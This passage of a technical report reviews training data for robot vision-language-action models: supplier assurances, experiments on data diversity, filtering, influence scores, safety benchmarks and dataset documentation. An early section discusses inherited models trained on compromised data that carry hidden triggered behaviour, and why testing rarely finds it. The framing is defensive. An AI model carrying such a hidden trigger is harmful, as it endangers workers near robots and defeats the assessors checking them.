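A robot maker can buy from a supplier that documents its data. NSA advises customers to require assurances about sources, and to consider demanding a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. The robot maker would need to do little more than negotiate and accept a smaller choice of models, though the supplier will probably charge for the work. Because the certificate covers only known compromised material, it would mainly give the customer somebody to hold responsible. NSA calls the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and asks suppliers to provide test results that show how well their filters work.

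The second possibility is to treat the inherited model as an unknown component and test what it does. Testing works well for ordinary weaknesses, such as poor recognition in dim light, because testers know to look for them, but it is poor at finding hidden behaviour. If one object out of 10,000 common ones triggers the behaviour, a test with 500 different objects has a 5% chance of including that object. *TMT* proposes detecting hidden behaviour while the robot is running, and reports early results from an attempt to clean corrupted models. After cleaning, three models succeeded in 91.8% to 94.6% of normal tasks, so they kept most of their skill.

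The robot maker can make testing more effective by limiting the inputs the model receives. A warehouse robot that accepts only 20 fixed commands can't receive a strange word, so such a word can't trigger a hidden response. However, the operator can no longer give free-form spoken instructions, and hidden responses to objects remain possible. The certified safety layer would reduce part of the remaining risk by stopping the arm from reaching a person too fast, whatever the reason. It might well let the robot pick up the knife, as long as the arm moved slowly and kept its distance.

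The third choice is to train from controlled data, with a known source for every item. Computing power is not the main obstacle for a modest model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, by a common rule of thumb. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters and used 260 billion tokens, so it would need about 2 × 10^22 operations. A modern graphics processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would take about 14,000 hours, so a hundred could finish in six days.

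Checking the data is much harder. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words per minute, one person would need about 6,500 working years to read 260 billion tokens. "Controlled" would therefore have to mean text and images from approved publishers that had passed automatic filters, rather than material that people had examined. The resulting model would also be trained on far less data than its competitors and would probably recognize fewer objects and instructions. A robot maker that accepted these limits would still need the robot episodes, with their own provenance.

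Controlled data are much more realistic for a person detector, which doesn't need to process language or model what objects are used for. A developer could train it entirely on images from its own signed recorders and from suppliers that can show where each image came from, perhaps a few million in total. Starting from a network trained on web images would require fewer recordings and might improve accuracy on unusual clothing or postures, so the developer should compare both versions on the same staged approaches. If the controlled version misses no more people than the other, the developer can use it, and the assessor can trace every training image to its source. The undisclosed web data would then be confined to the VLA, which sits behind the safety layer.

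## Experiments on how data quality changes robot behaviour

Signed records can show which episodes a robot learned from, but not whether those episodes made it better or safer. To test this, researchers train the same model on different selections of data and compare how the robots behave. They have found that robots tend to perform better when the data covers varied scenes, and that removing some demonstrations can help, including ones an expert would rate highly. But nearly all of these experiments measure task completion, which doesn't show whether the robot hit something along the way.

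### Varied scenes or more episodes

The clearest comparison on a real robot comes from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* They trained the robot model GO-1 on three samples of AgiBot World, each a tenth of the dataset: one drawn from only a tenth of the scenes, one containing only the tasks most relevant to the later tests, and one with a tenth of the episodes from every task. They then fine-tuned all three models on the same demonstrations and tested them on wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich, with 120 trials per model.

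On a scale where 1 is perfect, training on the sample with few scenes led to a score of 0.33, the sample of relevant tasks to 0.36 and the broad sample to 0.46. The broad sample did best even though fewer of its episodes contained the skills needed in the tests (59%, against 71% for the relevant tasks). When the testers added visual distractions or changed the objects and surroundings, the sample with few scenes scored 0.13 points lower than the broad sample, and the sample with few tasks scored 0.08 or 0.09 lower. For the warehouse robot, this is a reason to record crouching workers in many aisles instead of many times in one. Several of the researchers work for AgiBot, which made both the robot and the dataset, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the experiment.

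More episodes helped too. The score rose from 0.28 without any pre-training to 0.47 with 100,000 episodes and 0.58 with a million. Shi and colleagues fitted a curve to the distance from a perfect score:

shortfall = 1.24 · N^(−0.08)

where N is the number of episodes. To halve the shortfall, N would have to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.08), or roughly 5,800. Nobody should trust a curve through four points that far, but it suggests that sheer quantity is a slow way to make a robot reliable.

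Simulation makes it easier to vary one thing at a time. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reports an experiment in which every dataset had 1,000 demonstrations, spread over between 10 and 1,000 simulated worlds. Performance in 100 unseen scenes improved steadily with the number of worlds, even though the most varied dataset had only one demonstration per world on average. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) compares 76 policies for throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks. With more kinds of object in the data, the robot needed fewer demonstrations of each, but each additional kind helped less than the one before.

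Results from simulation do not always carry over to real robots. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained models on 50,000 simulated episodes with 10 to 100 classes of object. More classes improved the results in simulation, but on a real arm the gain soon levelled off. Each real result came from 30 attempts, with an uncertainty of up to 18 percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a moderate gain.

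The kind of variety also matters. In another simulated test, *InternData-A1* (2025) found that removing the long tasks (22% of the data) hurt performance more than removing the simple pick-and-place tasks (31%). A coverage figure that weights every episode equally would have counted the pick-and-place tasks as the larger loss.

### When data from other robots help

In the best-known experiment on pooling, the Open X-Embodiment collaboration combined episodes from 22 robots at 21 institutions in 2023. According to *Physical AI*, the model trained on this data, RT-1-X, beat the original methods on four of five small datasets, but on large datasets it did no better than a model trained for a single robot. The pooled data therefore helped only laboratories with few episodes of their own.

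*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) points out that most such gains were measured on robots already in the pool. Two well-known models needed between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations to adapt to new tasks and arms. Pooling reduces the local data a developer has to collect but does not eliminate it.

Newer studies disagree about whether adding data from other robots helps. Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, compared 89 models at the Toyota Research Institute in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. Data from other robots improved results on unfamiliar tasks and under changed conditions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, found that simply mixing datasets often made their models worse. Their real-world tests were unusually careful because the operators didn't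 know which model they were running.

Differences in the data probably explain much of the disagreement. The Toyota team used a curated selection from 12 robot setups and converted it to the format of its own robot's data. Wang and colleagues pooled data from grippers, many-fingered hands, humanoids and simulations. They also found that the result depends on how movements are recorded. Pre-training on the pool raised success on a simulated benchmark from 81.9% to 84.5% when they recorded movements relative to the gripper, but lowered it from 84.4% to 83.5% when they recorded movements relative to the room.

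Poor data seem to do more harm when pooled across robots than when used alone. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) describes models trained on recorded attempts and the rewards they earned. With expert recordings, one shared model did as well as separate models for each robot. When most of the recordings were poor, the shared model did much worse on two humanoids, which had few similar robots in the pool. Models trained only on a humanoid's own poor recordings did not show this drop.

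A developer can also choose the other robots' data more carefully. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) reports that matched recordings, in which different robots do similar things in similar scenes, helped a new robot more than adding more variety did.

Pre-training on data from one robot is sometimes enough. Shi and colleagues pre-trained the same type of model on data from either AgiBot's single robot or the Open X-Embodiment pool, then fine-tuned both versions on 100 demonstrations per task from another robot. Over five tasks, the single-robot version averaged 0.43 and the pooled version 0.38. This shows that pooling data from many robots is not essential, but not that it is harmful, because the two datasets differ in much more than the number of robots.

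Training a robot on recordings of people has much the same effect as training it on recordings of another robot. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a robot succeeded at clearing a table 25% of the time after learning the task from recordings of people, and 65% of the time after learning it from its own recordings.

None of these experiments tested whether a safe distance from people transfers between robots. A light arm may reasonably pass 30 centimetres from a worker, while a heavy one should stay a metre away. Training a heavy arm on data pooled from both could therefore improve its grasp but also lead it to come too close to people.

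### Slow demonstrations

Whether a demonstration counts as poor depends partly on how the trained policy is tested. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations from two experienced and two inexperienced operators on simulated tasks. When a robot had 25 seconds to place a nut on a rod, a policy needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the inexperienced operators to reach the same success rate. With 100 seconds, it needed only 1.11 times as many. Most of the apparent difference in quality on this task was slowness, which the policies had learned from the operators. In a second task, moving a can, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so the inexperienced operators' data had other faults there.

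A dataset with equal numbers of demonstrations from each group had to be about 13% larger than the groups' separate results predicted. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, the mixed data produced 47% success, compared with 52% for the inexperienced operators' data alone. Mixing driving styles apparently doesn't help a robot, although variety of scenes may.

Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in experiments on real robots. They adjusted the recorded movements so that similar images were paired with similar speeds, and the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53. Without this adjustment, they needed 2.5 times as much pre-training data to get the same improvement.

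A slow demonstration may be better when people are nearby. Suppose one operator slows down when a worker crouches beside the pallet and another does not. Adjusting both recordings towards the average speed would make the careful operator's example less cautious, and a scoring rule with a short time limit would also penalise it. Neither study tested this, so developers who use such methods should check their effect on episodes with people nearby.

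### Filtering by predictability

Developers already discard data by judgement. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, recall that the makers of OpenVLA, an open robot model, sharply reduced the share of DROID in their training data because it hurt performance. Their own method gives each episode a score based on mutual information, which measures how much the robot's situation S reveals about the movement A that follows:

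I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) measures how varied the movements are overall, and H(A | S) measures how uncertain the movement remains once the situation is known. If operators always steer left around an obstacle, no uncertainty remains, but if they choose left or right at random, one bit remains and the score falls. The method keeps the episodes that contribute most to the total score.

In a simulated task with a can, a policy trained on the filtered data beat one trained on all the data by over 10%, with 600 trials for each result. On a real Franka arm, Hejna and colleagues kept half the demonstrations and ran 15 trials per model. Training on the half they selected worked better than training on a random half in both tasks, but training on all the data worked slightly better for putting a pen in a cup. Half of the Franka demonstrations were deliberately clumsy, which probably made them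 easier to detect than ordinary mistakes.

Hejna and colleagues mention that an operator may see things that the robot's cameras can't, which makes the operator's movements look unpredictable. In the case of the crouching worker, an operator standing in the aisle sees the worker and stops the arm, but the camera records only a pallet, so the filter would treat the stop as noise. Filtering it out is somewhat reasonable, since a robot cannot learn to react to something outside its view. But the episode is also evidence that the camera is in the wrong place, and an assessor would want to see it before anyone deleted it.

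### Reweighting whole datasets

Another approach keeps every episode and changes how often training draws from each source. *Re-Mix* (2024) introduced learned sampling weights for robot data. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) finds the weights with less computation by using a small model. It gives more weight to sources where the small model's error exceeds that of a reference model trained on equal shares of each source. In the paper's example, one source is so noisy that no model can get its error below 0.90. On another, the small model has an error of 0.60 and the reference model 0.50. The comparison directs training to the second source, whereas weighting by raw error would concentrate training on the first.

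The experiment used 9,500 episodes from seven combinations of robot and task. Average success rose from 68.4% with equal shares to 76.2%, about the same as with the paper's version of *Re-Mix*, and the weakest task improved from 51.4% to 68.5%. The paper lists separate results for only five of the seven tasks. Judging by the published averages, success on the other two, wiping tables and handling mugs, fell from about 80% to 75%. The paper gives little detail on how one university team ran trials on five kinds of robot, so the result needs confirmation.

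### How influence functions rate one episode

Influence functions address a more direct question, which is how much later success would change if one episode were missing. A developer could retrain the model without each episode in turn, but that would take as many training runs as there are episodes. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the answer from one trained model and a small number of test runs. For an episode ξ, they calculate

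Ψ(ξ) = −∇J(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(ξ; θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, ℓ for the training error on the episode, and ∇ℓ for the slope of that error, or how it changes with each parameter. H contains the second derivatives of the average training error and determines how far the parameters move when an episode gains or loses weight. J is the average score over test runs, with +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and ∇J is its slope. Removing the episode from a dataset of n episodes changes J by about −Ψ(ξ)/n.

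The slope of J is hard to calculate because no formula describes how the real world responds to the robot, so the method estimates it from the test runs. For each run, it calculates which change in the parameters would have made the robot's movements more probable and multiplies this by the run's score. It then averages the results over all runs. Updating the parameters with this estimate makes the movements from successful runs more probable and those from failed runs less probable.

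Take a policy with a single parameter, the average height at which a gripper closes on a carton. The actual height varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Nine demonstrations show a height of 2 centimetres and one shows 7, so training produces θ = 2.5. If the training error for a demonstrated height a is (θ − a)²/2, its slope is θ − a. That gives −4.5 for the high demonstration and 0.5 for each of the others, and H is 1. The robot then makes four test runs:

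| Height in the test run | Outcome | Score | Score × (height − 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cm | Success | +1 | −1.0 |
| 2.5 cm | Success | +1 | 0 |
| 3.0 cm | Success | +1 | +0.5 |
| 3.6 cm | Failure | −1 | −1.1 |

The last column averages −0.4, so a lower grip should improve the score. For the high demonstration,

Ψ = −(−0.4) × 1 × (−4.5) = −1.8

Removing the high demonstration should raise the average score by 1.8/10 = 0.18. Since the score runs from −1 to +1, the success rate should rise by 9 percentage points. Removing one of the other demonstrations would lower it by about 1 point, so the method drops the high one. The estimate is approximate even in this simple case, because it assumes that θ falls by 0.45 centimetres, while retraining would lower it by 0.5.

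Now suppose that in the first test run the gripper lifted the carton but also caught a worker's fingertip. If a harmful success scores −1, the first entry in the last column becomes +1.0 and the average becomes +0.1. The influence of the high demonstration changes to +0.45, and removing it would now lower the score, so a demonstration that reduces task success can still improve safe success. Agia and colleagues scored only task success, but a developer could use the same formula and count contacts or excessive force as failures.

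### What the influence experiments found

Agia and colleagues tested their method on a Franka arm with 120 to 160 demonstrations per task. They used 25 runs to calculate the influences and 25 more to test each new policy. In one task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest lifted it. The team then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked, and the original policy failed every time. Policies trained on the data the method selected lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

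In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf. The original policy had linked a white background with pulling horizontally, which made a book stacked on top fall. Selecting the data raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. Filters based on the apparent quality of the demonstrations barely helped, because the demonstrations were well executed and the problem was how backgrounds and movements were combined. With 25 runs, the true success rate after selection could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%, but the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

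Later work extended the approach to larger models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, cut the computing time from about 8,055 to 26 GPU-hours and used the method to fine-tune the VLA π0 on six tasks with a two-armed ALOHA robot. Each model made 150 attempts:

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| All 720 demonstrations | 60.0% |
| Two thirds, chosen at random | 50.0% |
| Two thirds, chosen by expert quality ratings | 47.3% |
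| Two thirds, chosen by influence | 68.0% |

The difference between 68% and 60% could be due to chance, but that is much less likely for the difference between 68% and the results of the two other selections of the same size. Selecting recordings by expert ratings worked no better than selecting them at random, which should worry anyone who plans to qualify data by having specialists watch the recordings.

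*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares each training episode with a small set of good demonstrations instead of with test runs. An episode rates highly if learning from it would also reduce the error on those demonstrations. This improved success by up to 23.2% on simulated tasks and up to 30.0% on real ones, compared with methods that select data by similarity. The ratings depend on which demonstrations are chosen, so if none of them includes a person, an episode that teaches the robot to stop for people is not rated more highly for it.

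All the influence methods handle rare hazards poorly. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs has about a 2.5% chance of appearing in 25 runs, and a method that relies on outcomes can't trace a failure that hasn't happened. The methods also rate episodes one at a time. If five episodes teach the robot to stop for a crouching worker, losing any one may make little difference, so all five could rank as dispensable. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their selection method ignores such interactions. They also found a simulated task in which removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. A developer should therefore protect episodes with people nearby from automatic removal, and stage near-misses so that the method has relevant outcomes to analyse.

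### Failures and recoveries

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that ordinary demonstrations rarely include situations in which a robot needs to recover. Corrections recorded after failures supply some of these situations. In the simulated worlds of *Real2Worlds2Real*, adding more ordinary demonstrations eventually stopped helping, but adding corrective demonstrations after failed runs brought further gains.

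Recovery data take a lot of work to collect because robots can fail in so many ways. *EgoRecovery* (2026) describes a faster method, in which people set up a failed scene by hand, then record themselves correcting it from their own viewpoint. This produced more than ten times as many usable recordings per hour as steering a robot. Real robots trained on both these recordings and robot data, using a method that transfers the timing and size of each correction, succeeded more often from a failed start than those trained on robot recovery data alone. Simply adding the human recordings to the training data worked less well.

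Another option is to produce failures automatically. *FailSafe* (2025) pairs generated failures with recovery movements and keeps a movement only if it leads to a completed task. *Recova* (2026) proposes training separate policies for the task and for recovery, so that each can specialise. An assessor could also test the recovery policy by itself.

In all this work, a recovery counts as successful if the robot finishes the task. A robot may learn to pull back and push again when a carton will not slide into place, which is correct if the carton is stuck on a shelf edge but not if someone's hand is behind it. The dataset would need to include both cases, with the robot stopping and leaving the task unfinished when a hand is in the way.

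### What simulated episodes add

Developers usually have far more simulated episodes than real ones, so they have to decide how much each kind should count. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) writes the training error as

L = α · L_sim + (1 − α) · L_real

where α is the weight of the simulated data. With 10,000 simulated and 200 real episodes, α = 0.5 makes each real episode count 50 times as much as a simulated one.

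Adding simulated data to real data can greatly improve a robot's performance. In *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025), a robot hand handling one test object reached 73.3% success with real data alone and 93.3% when it also learned from 10,000 simulated episodes. Success rates in both cases stopped improving after about 200 real demonstrations. Training on both kinds of data together also worked better than training on one and then fine-tuning on the other, which reached 76.7%.

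Other results are less clear. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid on 100 real demonstrations per task and added 400 or 800 simulated ones. Success over three tasks rose from 46.7% to 53.3%, which is only 4 more successes in 60 trials. On the first task, both mixtures did worse than 800 simulated demonstrations alone, perhaps because the simulated images looked too different from the real ones. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) reports that additional simulated data raised one model's success on a real robot from 60% to 80% in one task and from 30% to 50% in another. A second model stayed at zero on both tasks with every mixture.

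These experiments concern objects, whose shape and weight a simulator can represent fairly well. None of them tested simulated people, so a developer can't use the robot hand's 20-point gain as evidence that training an arm with simulated workers will make it avoid real ones.

### Experiments that measured harm

Success rates can hide collisions because, in many standard tests, a robot that runs into a wall slides along it and carries on. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, 2026) tested simulated robots that follow everyday-language directions through buildings. Pham stopped the robots when they hit something, then added a guard that blocks risky forward moves. Across five navigation models, the guard reduced the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98% and raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. The guard needed no training, so this result supports adding a safety layer but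 isn't evidence that better data would help.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) contains simulated runs in which a robot arm completed its task but broke a safety limit. In one, the arm knocked a nearby object out of place and left it there. In another, the contact force rose sharply and fell within a single control step. Someone who looked only at the final scene might have used this second run as a good demonstration. Recording forces at a high rate would let a developer find such spikes before training.

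*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers a wider range of harm, with 13 categories. They include excessive force, heat, entry into forbidden space, unsafe or contradictory instructions, and vision failures when something blocks the view. It shows where a model is weak, but comparing models that differ in architecture, size and data can't show which of these caused the weakness.

*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) comes closest to an experiment on how training data affects safety. It generated 19,700 collision-free simulated demonstrations and used them to fine-tune several VLAs. Models trained on more varied data moved more safely, but their task success remained limited. The paper attributes this partly to clumsy generated movements and partly to a poor match between instructions and actions. Low success also makes the safety result harder to interpret, because a robot that stops early has fewer chances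 to hit something. A fair comparison would count collisions per metre of movement or per completed task.

Variety of training scenes is the only measure of data quality that experiments directly support as a predictor of safer movement, and those experiments were done in simulation. Mutual information, influence scores and expert ratings have only been compared with task success, and expert ratings failed to predict even that. Sima and colleagues sensibly counted any trial with a collision as a failure, but they did not report how many failures involved collisions. No published experiment appears to show that training data with better scores on the general measures in ISO/IEC 5259 makes a robot less likely to hurt someone.

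A useful experiment could be fairly small if it measured distance, which carries more information than a count of rare misses. A team could train two versions of the same VLA on equally large datasets, one of which includes 500 episodes of an operator stopping for a crouching person, and then measure how close each arm comes to a dummy behind a pallet. If the closest approach varies by 10 centimetres from run to run, about 63 independent trials of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-centimetre difference, whereas the earlier comparison of miss rates needed 23,500. The team should train each version several times, because two training runs on the same data can also produce different behaviour. The result would show whether these episodes change what the robot does near a person, but not how often it would still hit one.

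## How robot data is collected and documented in practice

Few robot developers record all their training data themselves. Most start from public datasets, then add recordings from a teleoperation centre and, later, from customers' sites. The people who document these data mainly want to help others train models, so they cover tasks and file formats better than they cover bystanders, calibration or known errors.

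### The main public datasets

Open X-Embodiment has the widest range of robots, while DROID and AgiBot World each used only one type. DROID's contributors took a single-armed Franka robot to 564 scenes and operated it with virtual-reality controllers. AgiBot recorded 13 times as many episodes in 106 scenes, using more than 100 identical two-armed robots, according to the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026).

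The largest of the newer robot datasets comes from the AI Robot Association in Japan. Its operators recorded over 80,000 hours with 56 Toyota robots at eight sites (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, *AIRoA MoMa*, 2026), and the association released 5,025 of those hours. The table combines these figures with those from Ye, Fu and colleagues (*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, 2026), Liu and colleagues, and *FineART* (2026).

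| Dataset | Episodes | Hours | Robots | Scenes or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment (2023) | 1 to 2.4 million, depending on the source | Not listed | 22 types | 527 skills |
| DROID (2024) | 76,000 | 350 | One type, single-armed | 564 scenes |
| AgiBot World Beta (2025) | 1 million | 2,976 | One type, two-armed | 106 scenes, 217 tasks |
| RoboMIND 2.0 (2025) | 310,000 | Over 1,000 | Six types | 739 tasks |
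| ABC-130K (2026) | 131,000 | 3,591 | One type, two-armed | 197 tasks |
| FineART (2026) | 40,543 | 1,718 | One type, two-armed | 151 tasks |
| AIRoA MoMa 5k (2026) | 1.18 million | 5,025 | One type, wheeled with one arm | 75 tasks, five sites |

Episode counts are a poor measure of dataset size. AIRoA MoMa 5k has 29 times as many episodes as FineART but only about three times as many hours, because its episodes are shorter. Each covers a single step and lasts 15 seconds on average, compared with two and a half minutes for FineART episodes.

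Cheaper equipment partly explains the growth. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) puts the cost of one ABC-130K recording station at $8,000, compared with about $20,000 for an earlier two-armed system. Recording without a robot makes it even easier to collect large amounts of data. The RealOmni-Open dataset, which *RxBrain* (2026) used, has over 13,000 hours of household work that people recorded with handheld grippers.

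### What the documentation covers

AIRoA MoMa 5k is the closest match to the warehouse robot because its robots have a wheeled base and one arm, and its tasks include restocking shelves. It is also unusually well documented, with each episode labeled by task, place in the sequence of steps, site and robot. Operators had to pass proficiency training before recording. Software then rejected episodes with lost signals, sudden jumps in joint position or unusual durations, and people checked random samples.

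The team also corrected some faults at their source, including a constant offset in some robots' joint sensors that made trained policies drift slowly. File checks can easily miss such a fault because the readings are consistent with one another. Each sensor value is also marked as new or as a repeat of the last one received, so that nobody mistakes an old force reading for a current one.

An assessor would still have trouble using the release as safety evidence. Its images are 100 milliseconds apart, so the nearest image can be up to 50 milliseconds from the moment of interest. If a worker and the arm are approaching each other at 2.6 metres per second, the resulting error in the distance between them can reach 13 centimetres, more than the 5 centimetres allowed for timing in the earlier calculation.

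The release also contains only successful steps. Only 0.06% of the 4 million episodes that the team used for its own training are labelled as failures. This selection may have removed protective stops, as may the filters that Xiaomi and the Qwen team used.

Other datasets have similar gaps. Of the 44 real-robot datasets that Ye and colleagues list, only nine have calibrated camera positions. Only two, RoboMIND and its successor, have failure labels, though two early grasping collections record whether each grasp succeeded. ArmnetBench, a smaller release, shows that failures can be published. It includes 3,118 attempts by trained robots, 2,288 of which failed.

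*RoboMIND 2.0* gives the most detail about operators. Its team rotated shifts because tired or distracted operators record worse data. At the end of each day, staff checked a random sample and reported problems to the collection team. Quality-control staff then watched the remaining videos and marked twelve kinds of fault, including unintended contact. An assessor could use the contact labels to find episodes in which the arm touched something it should have avoided.

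*FineART* describes a stronger separation of roles. One team steered the robots, a second wrote the labels and a third audited a "statistically significant sample" of them. This arrangement is fairly close to the independent review in nuclear data qualification, but "statistically significant" does not specify a sample size. By the rule of three, even an audit that found no errors in 300 labels would only show, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of all the labels were wrong.

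Figures for how often people appear in robot recordings are rare. Takanami and colleagues ran a person detector over every video before release and blurred the 8.6% in which the detector's confidence passed a set threshold. Bystanders are therefore fairly common in recordings from working sites, but the figure doesn't measure how close they were or what posture they were in. Any crouching people the detector missed were neither counted nor blurred.

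In one method of collecting data, the operator holds a handle on the robot's own arm, so the operator's hand may appear in the images. Ye and colleagues recommend this method for its low cost and precision, and they regard the visible hand as a difference in appearance that models can learn to ignore. It could be a more serious problem for safety, because every such episode shows an arm that keeps moving with a human hand right next to it.

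Measured against a short list of what qualification would require, current practice looks like this:

| Point | What the better datasets provide | What an assessor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Training robots for household, shop or factory tasks | A stated safety function, such as stopping for a person |
| Coverage | Counts of tasks, scenes, sites and robots | Counts of people by posture, distance and lighting |
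| Quality checks | Signal filters and staff who watch the videos | Error rates for the safety-critical episodes alone |
| Provenance | Site, robot and task for each episode | Calibration logs, operators' training and the rights of people filmed |
| Version history | Version tags and archived conversion software | A hash of the exact release and a list of its known errors |

### Errors that later users found

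*Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) tested a new calibration method on 20 of DROID's 564 scenes and found that some of the camera positions recorded in the dataset were wrong. Twenty scenes are too few to estimate how common these errors are, and the new method failed completely in 5 of them. Another group has since recalculated camera positions for over 70,000 DROID episodes. New users can use the recalculated positions, but models trained earlier learned from the old ones.

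*Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025) reports that many samples in AgiBot World Beta have errors in the recorded camera position, which the researchers detected by comparing the positions with depth measurements. The images look normal, but distances calculated from these positions are wrong.

The largest audit so far covers 10,208 hours from six families of datasets, including AgiBot World Beta, ABC-130K and RoboMIND. Ye and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in motion, extreme values and commands that didn't match the arm's movement. They also calculated the gripper's position from the joint angles and flagged results that differed from the recorded position by more than 1 centimetre or 2 degrees. Together the checks flagged 135 hours, or 1.3%. About three quarters of those hours came from InternData-A1, which mixes real and simulated episodes.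 The rate was 0.6% for AgiBot World Beta and 0.07% for RoboMIND.

The share of correct data could be lower than 98.7%. The thresholds for motion and extreme values were very generous, and the team derived them from each dataset's own values. For example, if 99% of a joint's speeds are below 1 radian per second and the slowest are near zero, the check flags only speeds above 11 radians per second. The software skipped comparisons that lacked the necessary measurements. None of the checks tested whether the camera positions were right, so AgiBot World Beta could do well in this audit despite its calibration errors. Ye and colleagues warn that defects may remain.

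Wrong instructions are harder to find, because each file is fine by itself and only the pairing is wrong. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) presents a method for finding demonstrations whose movements don't match their instruction. The researchers tested it in simulation by changing 30% of the labels in clean data. They used this known share to set the thresholds of some competing methods, but nobody would know the share for a real dataset. The method is promising, but the paper doesn't estimate how many labels in public datasets are wrong.

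Sources also report different sizes for the same dataset. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) lists DROID at 95,000 episodes and 500 hours instead of the usual 76,000 and 350, perhaps because the larger count includes failed attempts. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* lists 100,000 episodes for the Galaxea dataset, whereas Ye and colleagues list 20,500. Developers also select different parts of the available data. The Qwen team kept only three of the many datasets in Open X-Embodiment, about 600 hours, and the RLDX-1 team took 275,000 of AgiBot World's million episodes.

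Saying that a model "was trained on DROID" is therefore too vague for a safety case, which needs a hash or a list of the exact episodes.

### What 324 papers say about data and safety

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, shows more broadly how developers document their models. It checks the papers on 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use. GPT-5.1 made the resulting 48,276 yes-or-no decisions, judging one paper against one criterion at a time. It had to answer "no" unless the paper clearly supported a "yes". The highest-scoring model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of the criteria.

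Safety was the weakest area. Only 11 of the 324 models (3.4%) met any of the 18 safety criteria, and the average model met 0.3% of them. The survey found material on real-time reactions to hazards in 81% of the papers, but only one model met that criterion.

For data, 71% of the models met at least one of 11 criteria, mostly because of two that have little to do with documentation. About 49% of the models can learn from varied kinds of data, and 42% can adapt to new tasks with few examples. On average, fewer than 2% met each of the other nine, which include documenting what the training data contain, detecting gaps in them and complying with privacy rules.

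To test the method, experts scored three of the models. GPT-5.1 agreed with them on 96.6% of 447 decisions, but a program that always answered "no" would have agreed on 93%, because the experts answered "yes" only 31 times. GPT-5.1 missed 7 of those 31 and wrongly answered "yes" on about 1.9% of the rest. An average below 2% for the nine data criteria could therefore consist largely of false positives. Only one of the experts' 31 "yes" answers concerned safety, so the test provides little evidence of GPT-5.1's accuracy on safety.

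Scoring published papers also has limits, even when the scores are accurate. A company that keeps excellent calibration logs but never publishes them scores zero. A paper can earn credit for describing a feature that nobody outside the team has tested. Many of the models are research projects that no one plans to sell, and a finished robot's safety functions may be in a separate layer that a paper about the model wouldn't need to cover. The survey is good evidence that researchers rarely publish what an assessor would need, but it can't show whether manufacturers have it.

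### Teleoperation centres and data vendors

Commercial data are harder to examine than public data because usually only the buyer sees them. Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) reports, from interviews with robot makers, that vendors' data vary in quality. Zhang Yufeng, head of the robot company Unbounded Dynamics, said that collection facilities lack the complexity of real factories and shops. Several robot makers have therefore started collecting their own data.

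The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which released RoboMIND, both uses and sells data. Its facility has mock-ups of homes, shops and factories, more than 150 robots, and more than 100 devices that record data without a robot. The head of the facility said it had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of "high-quality" data to outside clients and was aiming for a million. Maniformer, a subsidiary of AgiBot, says it has already collected more than a million hours of high-quality data without robots. These are the sellers' own descriptions, and Yicai Global gives no error rates or acceptance criteria for either seller's data.

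The Beijing facility offers next-day delivery by processing each day's recordings automatically overnight. If 150 robots each recorded for six hours, a reviewer would need 900 hours to watch the recordings once, so a thorough human check by the next morning would take a very large staff. A buyer who needs data for a safety function should probably accept slower delivery and relabel a random sample before paying.

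Takanami and colleagues describe centres from which operators steer robots at other sites over a network, seeing only the robots' sensor data. This helps training because the operator can't react to a worker whom the cameras miss, so the cause of every stop is also in the recorded data. But it also makes recording riskier for anybody outside the cameras' view. Potter mentions accidents in which an operator forgot about the connected robot and moved in a way it couldn't handle.

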